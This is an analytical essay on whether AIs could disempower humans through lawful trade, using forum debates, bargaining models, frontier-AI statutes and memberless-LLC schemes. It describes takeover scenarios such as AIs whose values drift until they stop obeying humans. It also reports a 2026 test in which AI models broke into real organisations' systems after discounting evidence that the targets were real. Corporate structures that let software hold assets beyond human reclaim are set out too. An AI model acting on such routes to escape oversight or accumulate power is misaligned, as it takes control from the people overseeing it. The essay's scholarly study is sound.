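# Lawful displacement: could humans lose power to AI without any AI committing a crime?

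## What is the claim, and whom does it answer?

Lawful displacement occurs when humans lose wealth, political influence or their means of subsistence to artificial intelligence (AI) systems through acts that are legal at the time. It is one possible route to human disempowerment, in which humans collectively can no longer command resources or influence the outcomes that matter to them. Most research on how AI might cause disempowerment has studied AIs that deceive their developers, escape control and take power by force. A smaller body of work studies AIs that do none of these things but still come to hold most of the wealth and make most of the decisions, because they do the work better and more cheaply than people.

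A toy case of this appears in a 2025 forum exchange in the comments on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of short posts by Kulveit, an AI safety researcher. Kulveit had attacked a blog post by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour, for treating full automation as something no human choice could alter. Matthew Barnett, one of the company's founders, replied, and another commenter asked what he would say if AIs bought land that now grows food and used it for something else. In this scenario, the AIs break no law and hurt nobody directly, but over months or years large numbers of people find that they can no longer provide for themselves.

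Even if AIs commit no more crime than humans do, it does not follow that humans will fare well. Every purchase in the farmland case is legal, assuming no zoning rule forbids the new use. The sellers agree to the price and may profit greatly. The people who go hungry are not party to any of the contracts, and they would starve without any murder, theft or fraud taking place. The commenter allowed that one might call this an indirect form of violence, but no criminal code would have to treat it as one. This does not make the case likely, but a counterexample only has to be possible to refute the inference.

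Some people who doubt that AI is a catastrophic threat argue that the fear depends on a crime premise, the claim that future AIs would murder, steal, defraud or overthrow governments more than humans do. They think the premise is false and that this settles the matter. They may well be right about crime, but the farmland case is a problem for their argument even if they are.

### Barnett's position

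Barnett has a better argument than that. In an April 2024 post on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a page of short posts he began in 2020, he wrote that he expects unaligned AIs (AIs whose goals differ from human goals) to join society rather than overthrow it. They would campaign for legal rights, including legal personhood, which would let them own property, make contracts and sue or be sued in their own name. They would then take jobs and exchange their labour for property. He thinks such AIs could well leave humans better off on balance, since both sides gain from trade. He expects trade partly because war usually costs more.

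His moral objection to an AI takeover follows the same reasoning. On Kulveit's page he separated violent disempowerment, where AIs take power by force, from peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, where humans willingly hand over power through legal and economic processes. He thinks violent disempowerment would be bad and is possible but unlikely. He expects peaceful disempowerment to be good, or at worst neutral. He mainly objects to a sudden, unlawful or violent seizure of power against the wishes of human society, and has far fewer objections to AIs gaining power gradually through legal rights and trade. He would not slow AI development to reduce the risk of violence, because he thinks faster development could save billions of lives through medicine.

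The farmland case fits neither of his two categories well. It isn't violent disempowerment, because nobody takes anything by force. It is hardly voluntary either, at least for the people who starve, because only the landowners who sold were willing. "Humans willingly transfer power" conflates a decision by humanity with many separate decisions by individuals, each sensible for the person making it, whose combined result nobody chose.

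Barnett addresses outcomes separately from methods in a comment on Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), which links to a paper of the same title by the philosopher Leonard Dung. The paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could describe two very different worlds. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living and are generally well treated. In the other, they live in permanent poverty and oppression. He considers the first world acceptable and more or less the default, and the second much worse but less likely. He said an argument that doesn't separate the two can establish a broad and fairly harmless claim, then alarm readers as if it had established the narrow, horrifying one.

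Dung conceded that he could have explained the notion better. He had mainly meant oppression or extinction, though he thought both outcomes significant. He also pointed out that the ambiguity matters for his premise that disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of AI goals. Anyone confident that AIs will compromise with humans rather than wipe them out should think the prosperous world much more likely than the impoverished one.

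Barnett's complaint seems right, and it applies equally to arguments on his own side. Showing that AIs will obey the law does not establish which of the two worlds they will obey it in.

Humans could receive under 1% of world income and still live well if the economy grew enough. If their share fell from 100% to 1%, their total income would be unchanged once the economy had grown a hundredfold, and any further growth would be a gain. That expansion takes about 156 years at 3% a year and just under 18 at 30%, a rate consistent with Barnett's writing about AI speeding up growth at least tenfold. But if the human share fell to 1% within ten years while the economy grew at 30% a year, the economy would be only about fourteen times larger, and total human income would have dropped by some 86%. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the economy grows relative to how fast the human share falls.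 Even if total human income rises, how well people live will also depend on how they divide it and what food costs by then.

Barnett also made a moral argument in January 2025, in reply to Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He suggested that peaceful relative decline could be good from an impartial point of view. He argued that the world is not zero-sum, so a group can lose its dominance without its members becoming worse off (his example is the aristocracy in the industrial revolution). He also argued that AIs may be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. We let children grow up, form their own goals and become powerful, provided they do it peacefully and lawfully, and he sees no good reason to treat a sufficiently agentic AI differently. Part of his reasoning, given in his *Quick takes*, is that AIs are likely to be conscious on various physicalist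 views, which take consciousness to be physical, and that they will probably share many human social and moral concepts because they learn from human data.

One can accept all of this and still ask what happens to the people without farmland. If AIs matter morally, their gains count, and a falling human share is not bad in itself. This is a reason to worry less about the prosperous world, but it doesn't make that world more likely. A strictly impartial sum of gains and losses might be positive even if masses of humans were destitute, but Barnett does not make that argument.

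He replied to the farmland question that he would consider it bad if AIs acted in ways that left a large fraction of humans destitute and dying, and just as bad if a human caused it. For him, the important question is whether granting AIs legal rights makes such an outcome likely, and he thinks it doesn't. He expects automation to create so much wealth that it will be very easy to meet every human's material needs, with people living on income other than ordinary wages.

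So Barnett accepts the logical point and doesn't claim that lawful conduct guarantees human welfare. In his account, abundance protects people. He has also given up the defence, which many optimists would want to keep, that human wages will hold up. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work, will plausibly push human wages below what a person needs to survive. He added that he was not predicting starvation, because people could have other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) similarly argues that if labour is fully automated, wages may collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but most people will probably be vastly better off. Barnett and his critics therefore agree that human labour may become nearly worthless.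 They disagree about whether enough of the new wealth will reach people who have nothing to sell.

Commenters on Kulveit's page pressed him on this. The one who had asked about farmland thought it unwise to build a society in which machines do the work and more than 90% of people need welfare or charity to survive, because those people would have lost their bargaining power. The same commenter doubted that the abundance would consist of things humans want, and considered the number of jobs where customers insist on a human negligible compared with the number of people who depend on work. Another commenter imagined AIs outcompeting humans "fair and square" until they owned everything, including the rights to all water, partly because nobody had cared enough to guarantee people a minimum.

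Neither side offered numbers, but the critics were right to point out a gap in Barnett's answer. The claim that it would be very easy to feed everyone is about how much it would cost. Whether somebody pays depends on who holds the wealth, what they want and what the law requires them to do.

### The opposing thesis

In the same exchange, Kulveit quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett described his "modal tale of AI doom", the most likely way for things to go badly. In this scenario, AIs improve step by step and take over nearly all production within one to ten years. Humans retire because their labour is no longer worth much, and they cede real power while keeping their titles. Almost all the AIs are content to work for humans at first, but their values drift under environmental pressure and cultural evolution until they decide to stop listening to humans and follow different rules. Humans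 are then disempowered or go extinct. Barnett wrote that this would be very bad, and that it requires no deception and is compatible with near-perfect alignment. He gave it at most a 50% chance, mostly because honest AIs could help people see it coming. In 2025 he said it was still his best guess for how things could go wrong, but that he had been unclear about what he meant by disempowerment.

Almost everything in that story could be legal. Retirement is legal, and so is delegating decisions to a better adviser. The doubtful step is when the AIs start to follow different rules. That is a crime or a coup if they ignore the law, but it may be neither if by then they hold the offices and votes needed to amend it.

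*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for taking this kind of story seriously. It argues mainly that humans could lose power permanently without any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize it or any sudden jump in what AIs can do. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they could not run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens the deliberate steering and removes the dependence. The losses can also reinforce one another, since whoever has economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. In this account, humans can lose power even if no AI wants them out of the way, as long as AI is the more competitive choice in one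 institution after another.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence but stay well off in absolute terms, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer reliably meet basic needs, even if the economy as a whole is enormously rich. Barnett's prosperous world involves only relative disempowerment. His impoverished world combines absolute disempowerment with oppression, but the farmland case shows that absolute disempowerment can happen without oppression.

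The disagreement is mostly about whether a relative loss eventually becomes absolute. Barnett thinks it can stay relative indefinitely under a decent legal order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people who have lost their share will sooner or later lose the means of defending what is left. Their thesis, gradual disempowerment, is also a little broader than lawful displacement, because it could involve plenty of bribery or fraud, which lawful displacement excludes by definition. Lawful displacement is therefore harder to demonstrate, but a demonstration would hold even if an opponent were entirely right about AI crime rates.

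### What "lawful" means, and what there is to lose

Ian Turner, commenting on Kulveit's forum post, asked Barnett what "peacefully and lawfully" could mean once AIs are far more capable than people, since humans would presumably also be weaker in the courts and in the use of force. Barnett answered that each of us is already hopelessly weak against everyone else combined, and the law protects us anyway. Turner's question still raises a real difficulty, because if AIs come to write the laws, they can make anything they do lawful.

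An act is lawful here if the rules in force at the time permit it. The farmland purchases stay lawful even if a legislature bans such sales a year later. A rule change, meaning an alteration of law, tax or constitution by the procedure the law prescribes, is also lawful, however badly it treats people. Forging a ballot or defying a court order is unlawful, even if an amnesty follows. A lawful act may still be unjust, and the people affected may not have agreed to it.

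*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, where AIs hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to get food and shelter and to build a decent life; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales was writing about AIs that actively seize power, and concluded that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely strong kinds of AI empowerment. That warning is useful for the lawful case too, because AIs could become very rich without humans losing anything they need.

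The losses to examine in lawful displacement are those of economic share (the fraction of total income or wealth that belongs to humans), political weight and subsistence. Losing subsistence is the central material part of what Bales calls incapacitation, and losing political weight corresponds roughly to disenfranchisement. His scheme has no counterpart for losing economic share, presumably because a smaller fraction doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

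They happen under different conditions. The human economic share can fall only if something other than a human ends up owning wealth. If people own all the AIs and everything the AIs produce, the share stays at 100% even when no human has a job. People can lose political weight without any change in ownership if officials come to rely on AIs for the work, revenue and force that they used to need from citizens. People can also keep political weight after their economic share collapses, since votes aren't allotted by wealth. Subsistence depends on the resources of the poorest people and on the price of food, water and shelter. Humans could all eat well while owning 1% of the world, and a billion people could starve while humans owned 60% of it, if a few families held that 60% and AIs were bidding for the land.

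## Would a low AI crime rate show that humans are safe?

It helps to write the crime premise and the conclusion people draw from it as separate probabilities. Let D be human disempowerment, and let C be AI crime on a scale large enough to bear out the crime premise. Then

P(D) = P(C) · P(D given C) + (1 − P(C)) · P(D given not C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that large-scale AI crime has a 10% chance of happening, and that humans lose power in 50% of the worlds where it happens and 30% of the worlds where it doesn't. The formula puts the probability that humans lose power at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32. If someone then proved that AIs will never commit crime on that scale, P(C) would fall to zero, but the total would still be 0.30.

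With different numbers, crime could be most of the problem. If disempowerment without crime had only a 1% chance, the total would be 0.059, and removing crime would cut it to 0.01. So anyone who thinks law-abiding AIs would be enough to keep humans safe is assuming that P(D given not C) is tiny. Barnett does think it is tiny, at least if D means destitution rather than a small share of a very large economy. But his reason is abundance, and a low crime rate is no substitute for abundance. The dispute over lawful displacement is almost entirely about how large P(D given not C) is.

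### Why AIs might keep the peace

The best argument for a low P(C) comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided. In his model, A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would destroy value worth c_A to A and c_B to B. If both care only about their expected gain, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Because fighting always destroys something, that range is never empty.

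In Fearon's example, two parties dispute $100. Each can fight, at a cost of $20, for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

Barnett relies on the model because it doesn't require the parties to like each other. In the comments on Leong's post, he pointed out that simple economic models already treat people as sharing no goals with strangers, yet rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs. He also noted that most people he asks expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds emulated on computers, to trade with everyone else even after becoming far more capable. He thinks these people have no good reason to predict something different for AIs.

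In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) applies the same reasoning to ordinary crime. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Stealing would risk getting it caught and shut down, which would end its paperclip production, but if the law lets it own property, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett makes an exception for AIs that want to steal for its own sake, but he thinks these are a small fraction of possible AIs.

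Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied to Barnett under Leong's post that economists still don't agree on what causes wars, and that under the same theory, bargaining can fail in several ways, such as when the parties disagree about who would win. Dai imagined AIs that think they have a 99% chance of winning and humans who think their own chance is 50%. In Fearon's $100 dispute, those AIs would hold out for at least $79 and the humans for at least $30, a total of more than $100. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so this disagreement must come from private information that each side has reasons to misrepresent. Dai expects human beliefs to be much less accurate about a conflict with AIs than about wars between humans, which have a long record to learn from.

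Dai thought the second kind of failure, a lack of credible commitments, was perhaps the more likely cause of war. A deal that suits both parties today offers little security if one of them will soon be strong enough to break it. Humans might not be able to tell whether AIs that had agreed to peace would dispossess them later. Fearon lists a third kind of failure, over prizes that nobody can divide, but he finds it less convincing, and Powell (2006) argues that it is really a commitment problem.

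Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a philosophy paper, argues that both main kinds of failure are especially likely between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. The two sides might also struggle to agree on limits to the fighting, such as sparing cities, if AIs have no cities of their own. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that under present law humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where whatever one side does, the other does best by destroying or permanently disempowering it. Like Barnett, it proposes giving AIs basic private-law rights as a way out.

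Barnett accepted that a war caused by human irrationality was plausible, and suggested that "plausible" might mean a probability above 10%. But he didn't see why war should be the default. He argued that humans are already irrational and mostly live in peace, and asked why replacing one irrational party with a rational one would make war more likely.

In the comments on Barnett's post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that most people never seriously consider theft or murder, because they care deeply about how they look to people they respect. Perhaps 1% lack this motive, and the other 99% keep them in check. If nearly everyone lacked it, honest police and judges would be much harder to find. Barnett thinks Byrnes has the explanation backwards. In his view, social norms spread because they work, and rational AIs facing similar problems would adopt similar ones.

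Neither has much direct evidence. Fearon's model gives a reason to expect peace between parties whose strength is known and fairly stable, but AI may meet neither condition.

### Peace on what terms?

If Barnett is right about all of this and P(C) is very low, Fearon's model predicts that humans and AIs will strike a deal, but the deal can be terrible for humans. In the $100 example, if the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95% and their cost of fighting falls to $2, fighting is worth $93 to them, so humans can get at most $7. If a war would still cost humans $20, they would expect to lose $15 by fighting and would do better to accept a deal that gave them nothing. The model predicts peace as firmly here as it did when the split was roughly even.

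Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humans for a related reason. The stronger party loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens, and he remarks that strategic models of war don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

Byrnes made the same objection more vividly in a comment on Barnett's post. He imagined an AI that expects to profit from releasing a pandemic, despite a 40% chance of being caught. The "negotiated solution" is for people to pay it not to, which is extortion. He then imagined AIs agreeing among themselves to take everything humans own. As the AIs stand to lose less from war and humans have less to offer, the bargain gets worse for humans, until the AIs offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides would still prefer that deal to war.

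Barnett replied that such scenarios could arise, but he didn't think they would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed. He argued that AIs would create so much value that humans could still secure something like a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes how well humans lived before AI from how well they would live if negotiations with AI broke down. Bargaining guarantees humans only the second level of welfare. If AIs can make a breakdown very harmful to humans, a deal can be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave humans worse off than before AI existed.

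In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up at most a share of

1 − θ + γ

where θ is the fraction of its output it could produce without human help, and γ is the damage humans could do to it if talks failed, as a fraction of its maximum output. In the version Mohseni uses for computations, if AI has made resources s times as productive in human hands, humans need a share of 1/s to live as well as they did before. Suppose s is 10, so they need a tenth. If the AI could do 80% of its work without them and they could do it no damage, it would be willing to give up as much as a fifth, and humans could come out ahead. At 95% it would give up at most a twentieth. No deal it would accept could then restore their old standard of living, even though they now need only a tenth of what they used to have.

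So growth makes humans cheaper to support, but it gives an indifferent AI no reason to support them. Humans also can't rely on γ, because the same amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more.

In Mohseni's account, AIs that outbid humans for land, energy and materials also reduce what humans would have left if cooperation ended. This can happen without war or threats, as in the farmland case.

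Barnett also argues against this, saying that hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so nobody has much reason to fight them. He expects that as humans lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but less worthwhile. He acknowledges that people destroy wild animals' habitats without having anything against the animals, but he thinks humans differ because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance themselves to keep up. He adds that AIs might also protect weaker agents because they expect to become obsolete one day themselves. Byrnes doubts that a norm of protecting weaker agents would hold unless someone enforced it.

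Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's point, that humans keep what they had if the AI can get what it wants without taking any of it. That depends mainly on whether AIs will want the same land and energy as humans, and an AI with open-ended goals probably would. The model assumes that AIs will come to need humans less, which might not happen, and an AI that cared about people could treat them well without being forced to. But neither possibility has much to do with whether AIs commit crimes.

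### What a crime rate would measure

Whether AI systems will commit few crimes is still an open question. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models from several companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Google, entered the computer systems of real outside organisations. Anthropic reported that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their targets were real. A person who knowingly entered such systems without permission would normally be committing a crime.

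These incidents make it hard to defend a P(C) near zero. They can't be used to estimate the crime rate in everyday use, because the tests asked the models to hack something. They are also no evidence either way about lawful displacement, because an AI that had never broken into anyone else's computer could still buy the farmland.

Even a reliable crime rate would be a poor guide to human safety, because a low rate across many AIs can still mean many crimes. Suppose 8 billion humans commit one serious crime a year per thousand people, or 8 million crimes. If a trillion AI agents offended at a hundredth of that rate, they would commit 10 million, more than all humans combined. It also isn't clear whether a thousand copies of a model that commit the same fraud should count as one offender or a thousand. In *Superintelligence and Law*, law professor Kolt (2026) cites legal research on how to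 count AIs. Kolt also notes that AI agents lack legal personhood, though they can do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them. Official figures that counted only convicted AIs would therefore show no AI crime.

The rate also depends on what the law forbids. If a legislature banned AIs from buying farmland and some kept buying it, recorded AI crime would rise. It would fall again if the legislature repealed the ban, even though just as many people might go hungry. Byrnes's objection to Barnett also applies here. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it can look for a way to break the rule unnoticed, which would add to the crime rate, or a way to get the rule changed, which would not.

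A more serious problem is that an actor who can win lawfully has less reason to break the law. Say a theft would bring an AI $100, with a 40% chance that it gets caught and loses $100 instead. On average the theft is worth $20. The AI will steal if the best legal use of its time brings in $10, and trade if it brings in $30. This example puts numbers on Barnett's paperclip argument, which is a good argument for a low P(C). But the better AIs are at making money lawfully, the faster they can displace humans that way, so the same improvement could both reduce AI crime and speed up lawful displacement.

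Suppose the 30% risk without crime in the formula is an average over two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AIs obey the law because they care about people, and the risk of disempowerment is 5%. In the other, they obey it because doing so benefits them, and the risk is 55%. Suppose a reform then gives AIs better legal opportunities and turns all the high-crime worlds into worlds of the second kind. Large-scale crime disappears, but the total risk rises slightly, from 0.32 to 0.325. These numbers are also invented, and different ones could make the reform look excellent. But we can infer little about human safety from a low AI crime rate unless we also know why AIs are obeying the law.

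### The grey zone

"Not C" covers more than lawful displacement. A world without large-scale AI crime could still contain scattered crimes and plenty of conduct that breaks some rule but isn't murder, theft or a coup.

Kolt describes a startup whose founder leaves the early work to unsupervised AI agents. One agent scrapes websites for market data and may have breached their terms of service. Another searches patent databases for ideas and may have infringed a patent. A third writes glowing forecasts for investors and may have committed fraud. Whether any of them did these things depends on the facts, and the founder might never find out.

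The same uncertainty runs through most of the ways to gain wealth and power:

- **Antitrust.** A company may generally take over a market by being better or cheaper, but it may not fix prices with its rivals. Two AI pricing systems that each learn to keep prices high, without ever communicating, fall somewhere in between.
- **Deception.** A false statement that induces someone to sell can be fraud. A very persuasive selection of true statements usually isn't.
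- **Bribery.** Paying an official for a vote is a crime, but in many countries a campaign donation is legal, and so is a well-paid job after the official leaves office.
- **Undue influence.** Courts can undo a gift or contract if one party exploited another's trust or dependence. This is usually a civil matter, and the transfer stands unless someone challenges it. People who ask an AI for advice on everything may be the least likely to challenge it.

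One way to test how much displacement depends on unlawful conduct is to remove every unlawful act from a scenario and see whether humans still lose. In the farmland case they do, because no one broke the law. The same is true of falling wages, since an employer who switches to cheaper AI labour need not deceive or bribe anyone.

In other cases, illegal conduct changes how quickly AIs gain power. Suppose AIs hold 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows lawfully at 20% a year while human wealth grows at 5%. AIs would own half of everything after about 34 years. If price-fixing and misleading sales added five percentage points to their growth, it would take about 26 years, so strict enforcement would delay that point by about eight years. But if AI wealth also grew lawfully at only 5%, the AI share would rise only through illegal conduct, and strict enforcement would prevent the rise entirely.

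Illegal acts probably matter more in politics, where bribing a single legislator can win a vote that honest lobbying would have lost. In a comment on Leong's post, Dai listed scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft as ways AIs might gradually dispossess humans. Only persuasion is normally lawful, so not all of his scenario counts as evidence for lawful displacement. How much of it could still happen under good policing depends on how much AIs could achieve by persuasion alone.

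### Laws built on the crime premise

Lawmakers have mostly focused on crime and sudden disaster. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the model's conduct must be a cyberattack or something that, if a human did it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft". Theft includes theft by false pretense, so a large enough fraud could qualify.

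New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly the same definition. A law firm's summary by Pozza, Scott and White gives the same thresholds and lists murder, assault and theft. Kolt's quotations of both statutes also include extortion. An earlier version of the New York bill, quoted in the commentary *RTFB*, referred more broadly to crimes in the state's penal law that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That version would have covered many more offences, but it too was based on what would be a crime if a human did it. The final act also excludes some risks, including those from lawful activity of the federal government, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

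The farmland case would almost certainly fall outside both definitions. Far more than 50 people might die, but they would die over months or years as a result of thousands of separate sales, which would be hard to describe as a single incident. The landowners have lost no property, since they sold it at a price they accepted. A human who bought the same fields would not be guilty of murder or theft, and if the AIs' owners told them to invest in land, the AIs haven't evaded anyone's control. A developer could truthfully report that its models posed no catastrophic risk under either definition while those models were buying up a country's farmland.

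The two laws deal with sudden disasters and don't claim to cover every way AI could harm people, so this is only a weak criticism of them. Land-use rules, competition law or a guaranteed income might deal with the farmland case better than a statute about AI developers. But a legislature would first have to decide that the purchases were a problem even though nobody had committed a crime.

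## What can AIs own or control under existing law?

Under today's law, the AIs in the farmland case could not buy a field in their own names. The buyer on a deed must be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, and an AI is neither. LoPucki (2018) explains in *Algorithmic Entities* that the law treats even an intelligent program as property. Software can hold the password to a bitcoin wallet, which gives it practical control over the money, but LoPucki points out that it could not buy or lease land with that money, open a bank account or sue a supplier.

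An AI can lawfully get around this in two ways. It can run a company that owns the land, or it can have de facto control, which means making the decisions about an asset or office that legally belongs to someone else.

### Companies without people

A limited liability company (LLC) is a common American business form. Its owners, called members, are not normally responsible for its debts, and they run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that they can write more or less as they like. Law professor Shawn Bayern saw an opening for software in this freedom. Bayern (2014) suggested that an LLC with no members would be a useful legal form for software that runs on its own, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends a method with four steps:

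1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives the company an operating agreement under which it acts as a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any machinery the software depends on, along with the rights to the software.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The software still isn't a legal person, and the company now owns it. But the company is a legal person, so it can buy a house, sign contracts and go to court, and the software decides when it does. LoPucki adds that American companies have some rights to privacy and free speech, and can spend money on political campaigns. The software could also have its company form other companies and put other programs in charge of them.

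None of this needs advanced AI. One of Bayern's examples is a program that runs a network of vending machines, paying people to install and restock them. If somebody sues the company, it needs a lawyer, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

The main legal objection, from Matt Scherer, is that courts would not let an LLC carry on after its last member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons. Bayern answers that a definition doesn't override the rest of a statute, and that several statutes expressly allow for LLCs without members. Virginia lets an LLC start with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. A model act that several states have followed gives a company 90 days without members before it must dissolve, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even a dissolved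 company can still sue and sell property while it winds up, which can take years.

Bayern is probably right that the statutes don't rule out memberless companies. But he concedes that legislatures had more ordinary uses in mind, such as companies that lawyers set up in advance and keep until a client needs one. A judge who disliked the idea of a company run by software could say that it differs from what the legislature intended.

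The judge might never get the chance, because the founder can avoid the problem, for example by creating two LLCs, making each the sole member of the other and then leaving both. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can survive without members but accepts that this arrangement would probably work, since each company has the other as a member.

Bayern's other method keeps human members but makes them powerless. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers, who each receive a small fee for joining. Any new decision needs 990 votes, and the founder pays 20 members to vote no every time. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the software's instructions stand. Four friends who supported the project could do much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. Relying on a single friendly member would be riskier, because that person could ordinarily rewrite the agreement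 and take the profits.

Bayern thought that AIs could not control corporations, because corporate boards must consist of humans. LoPucki found that Delaware lets a corporation's charter eliminate the board, and tested this by registering BA 230 Corporation with a charter that put an LLC in charge. Delaware accepted the filing, but this is modest evidence, because the state office did not rule on whether the arrangement would hold up in court. The test also left open who or what can manage the LLC.

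### Would anyone stop them?

Bayern describes a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours learn that it belongs to a robot's LLC. If they sue, the right remedy is unclear. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would give the seller a windfall, and Bayern doubts that the neighbours have a legal claim at all. Courts in other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the state that chartered it, so a founder needs only one state that allows such companies. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) concluded that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent them.

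LoPucki agrees that companies run by software would be hard to stop, and finds this alarming. In some places, forming a company takes as little as an hour or costs as little as $70. LoPucki notes that if ten jurisdictions were each 90% likely to ban such companies, and a program had a copy of its company in all ten, an average of one copy would survive. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%.

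LoPucki mostly fears crime. Nobody can imprison a company with no people in it, so LoPucki expects such companies to do best in criminal business. The article's point about identity matters more for lawful displacement. A company would give an AI a lawful identity that banks and suppliers already understand, so the AI could trade without committing fraud by posing as a human.

Bayern sees little danger in this, because software can already do nearly as much with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that a person has scruples, fears prison and can't be copied. Ownership also differs, because a human collaborator can usually take the property back, whereas if two companies own each other, no human has a claim to what they earn.

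However, a memberless company would face practical obstacles when dealing with banks. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how a bank checks an LLC before lending to it. The bank looks the company up in the state's registry, identifies the people who manage it and contacts them to confirm that whoever is asking for the money has the authority to do so. LoPucki expects hired humans to open accounts and appear in court for the company, but a careful bank would want to know who had hired them. A memberless company could probably run vending machines or rent out data storage, but it would have more trouble borrowing enough to buy up farmland.

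### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues propose legal recognition for companies run by AI but owned by humans. They call such a company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would need new legislation, but they think the step is small because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through software. Their main aim is accountability. If dozens of short-lived AI copies together cause some harm, a court needs to know whom to hold responsible. With an A-corp, there would be a single company to sue and a named human behind it.

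An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, which many states don't require of an LLC's owners. A sale of the company would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and whatever held that key could spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other AIs. For example, it could allow one to make purchases of up to $100 and another to inspect a computer network without changing it. A bank or supplier could check each permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Anything an AI did with a valid permission would count as the company's own act. If the manager gave broad powers to an AI that squandered the money, the manager would have no legal remedy.

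The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do now. Courts could make them pay from their other assets if they had given the company too little money to cover the harm it might do, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Owners who ordered something unlawful would be personally liable for it, and anyone who negligently built a harmful AI might be liable too. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept stricter liability if this proved too lenient. They also expect the law will eventually have to require AIs to act through A-corps when dealing with the public.

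In a footnote, they consider what happens when the AIs running an A-corp and its owner want different things. The owner could take out all the assets as dividends and close the company, so ownership would give them real power. But if the company was doing well, the owner might prefer to let the AIs spend some of its assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Humans would still legally own everything, but AIs would decide how some of it was used.

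One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AIs accumulate resources. Arbel and colleagues respond by asking what the alternative is. Without A-corps, there is a good chance that the profits from automation will go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. These taxes might also do less damage than taxes on people, since AIs may not want leisure and so may not work less when taxed. Humans would also still have the vote, which they could use to keep AIs out of critical sectors or to let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

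The comparison is fair, and a public register of owners would make the taxes easier to collect. But the answer relies on politics for nearly all the protection. It works if voters can still get their way once AIs run much of the economy, which people who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt.

### Control without ownership

AIs can gain de facto control of a company without a new kind of legal entity or clever drafting. In the startup that Kolt describes, the AI agents might buy market data, negotiate a patent licence and sue a supplier that failed to deliver. The founder still owns the startup but may know little about what it is doing.

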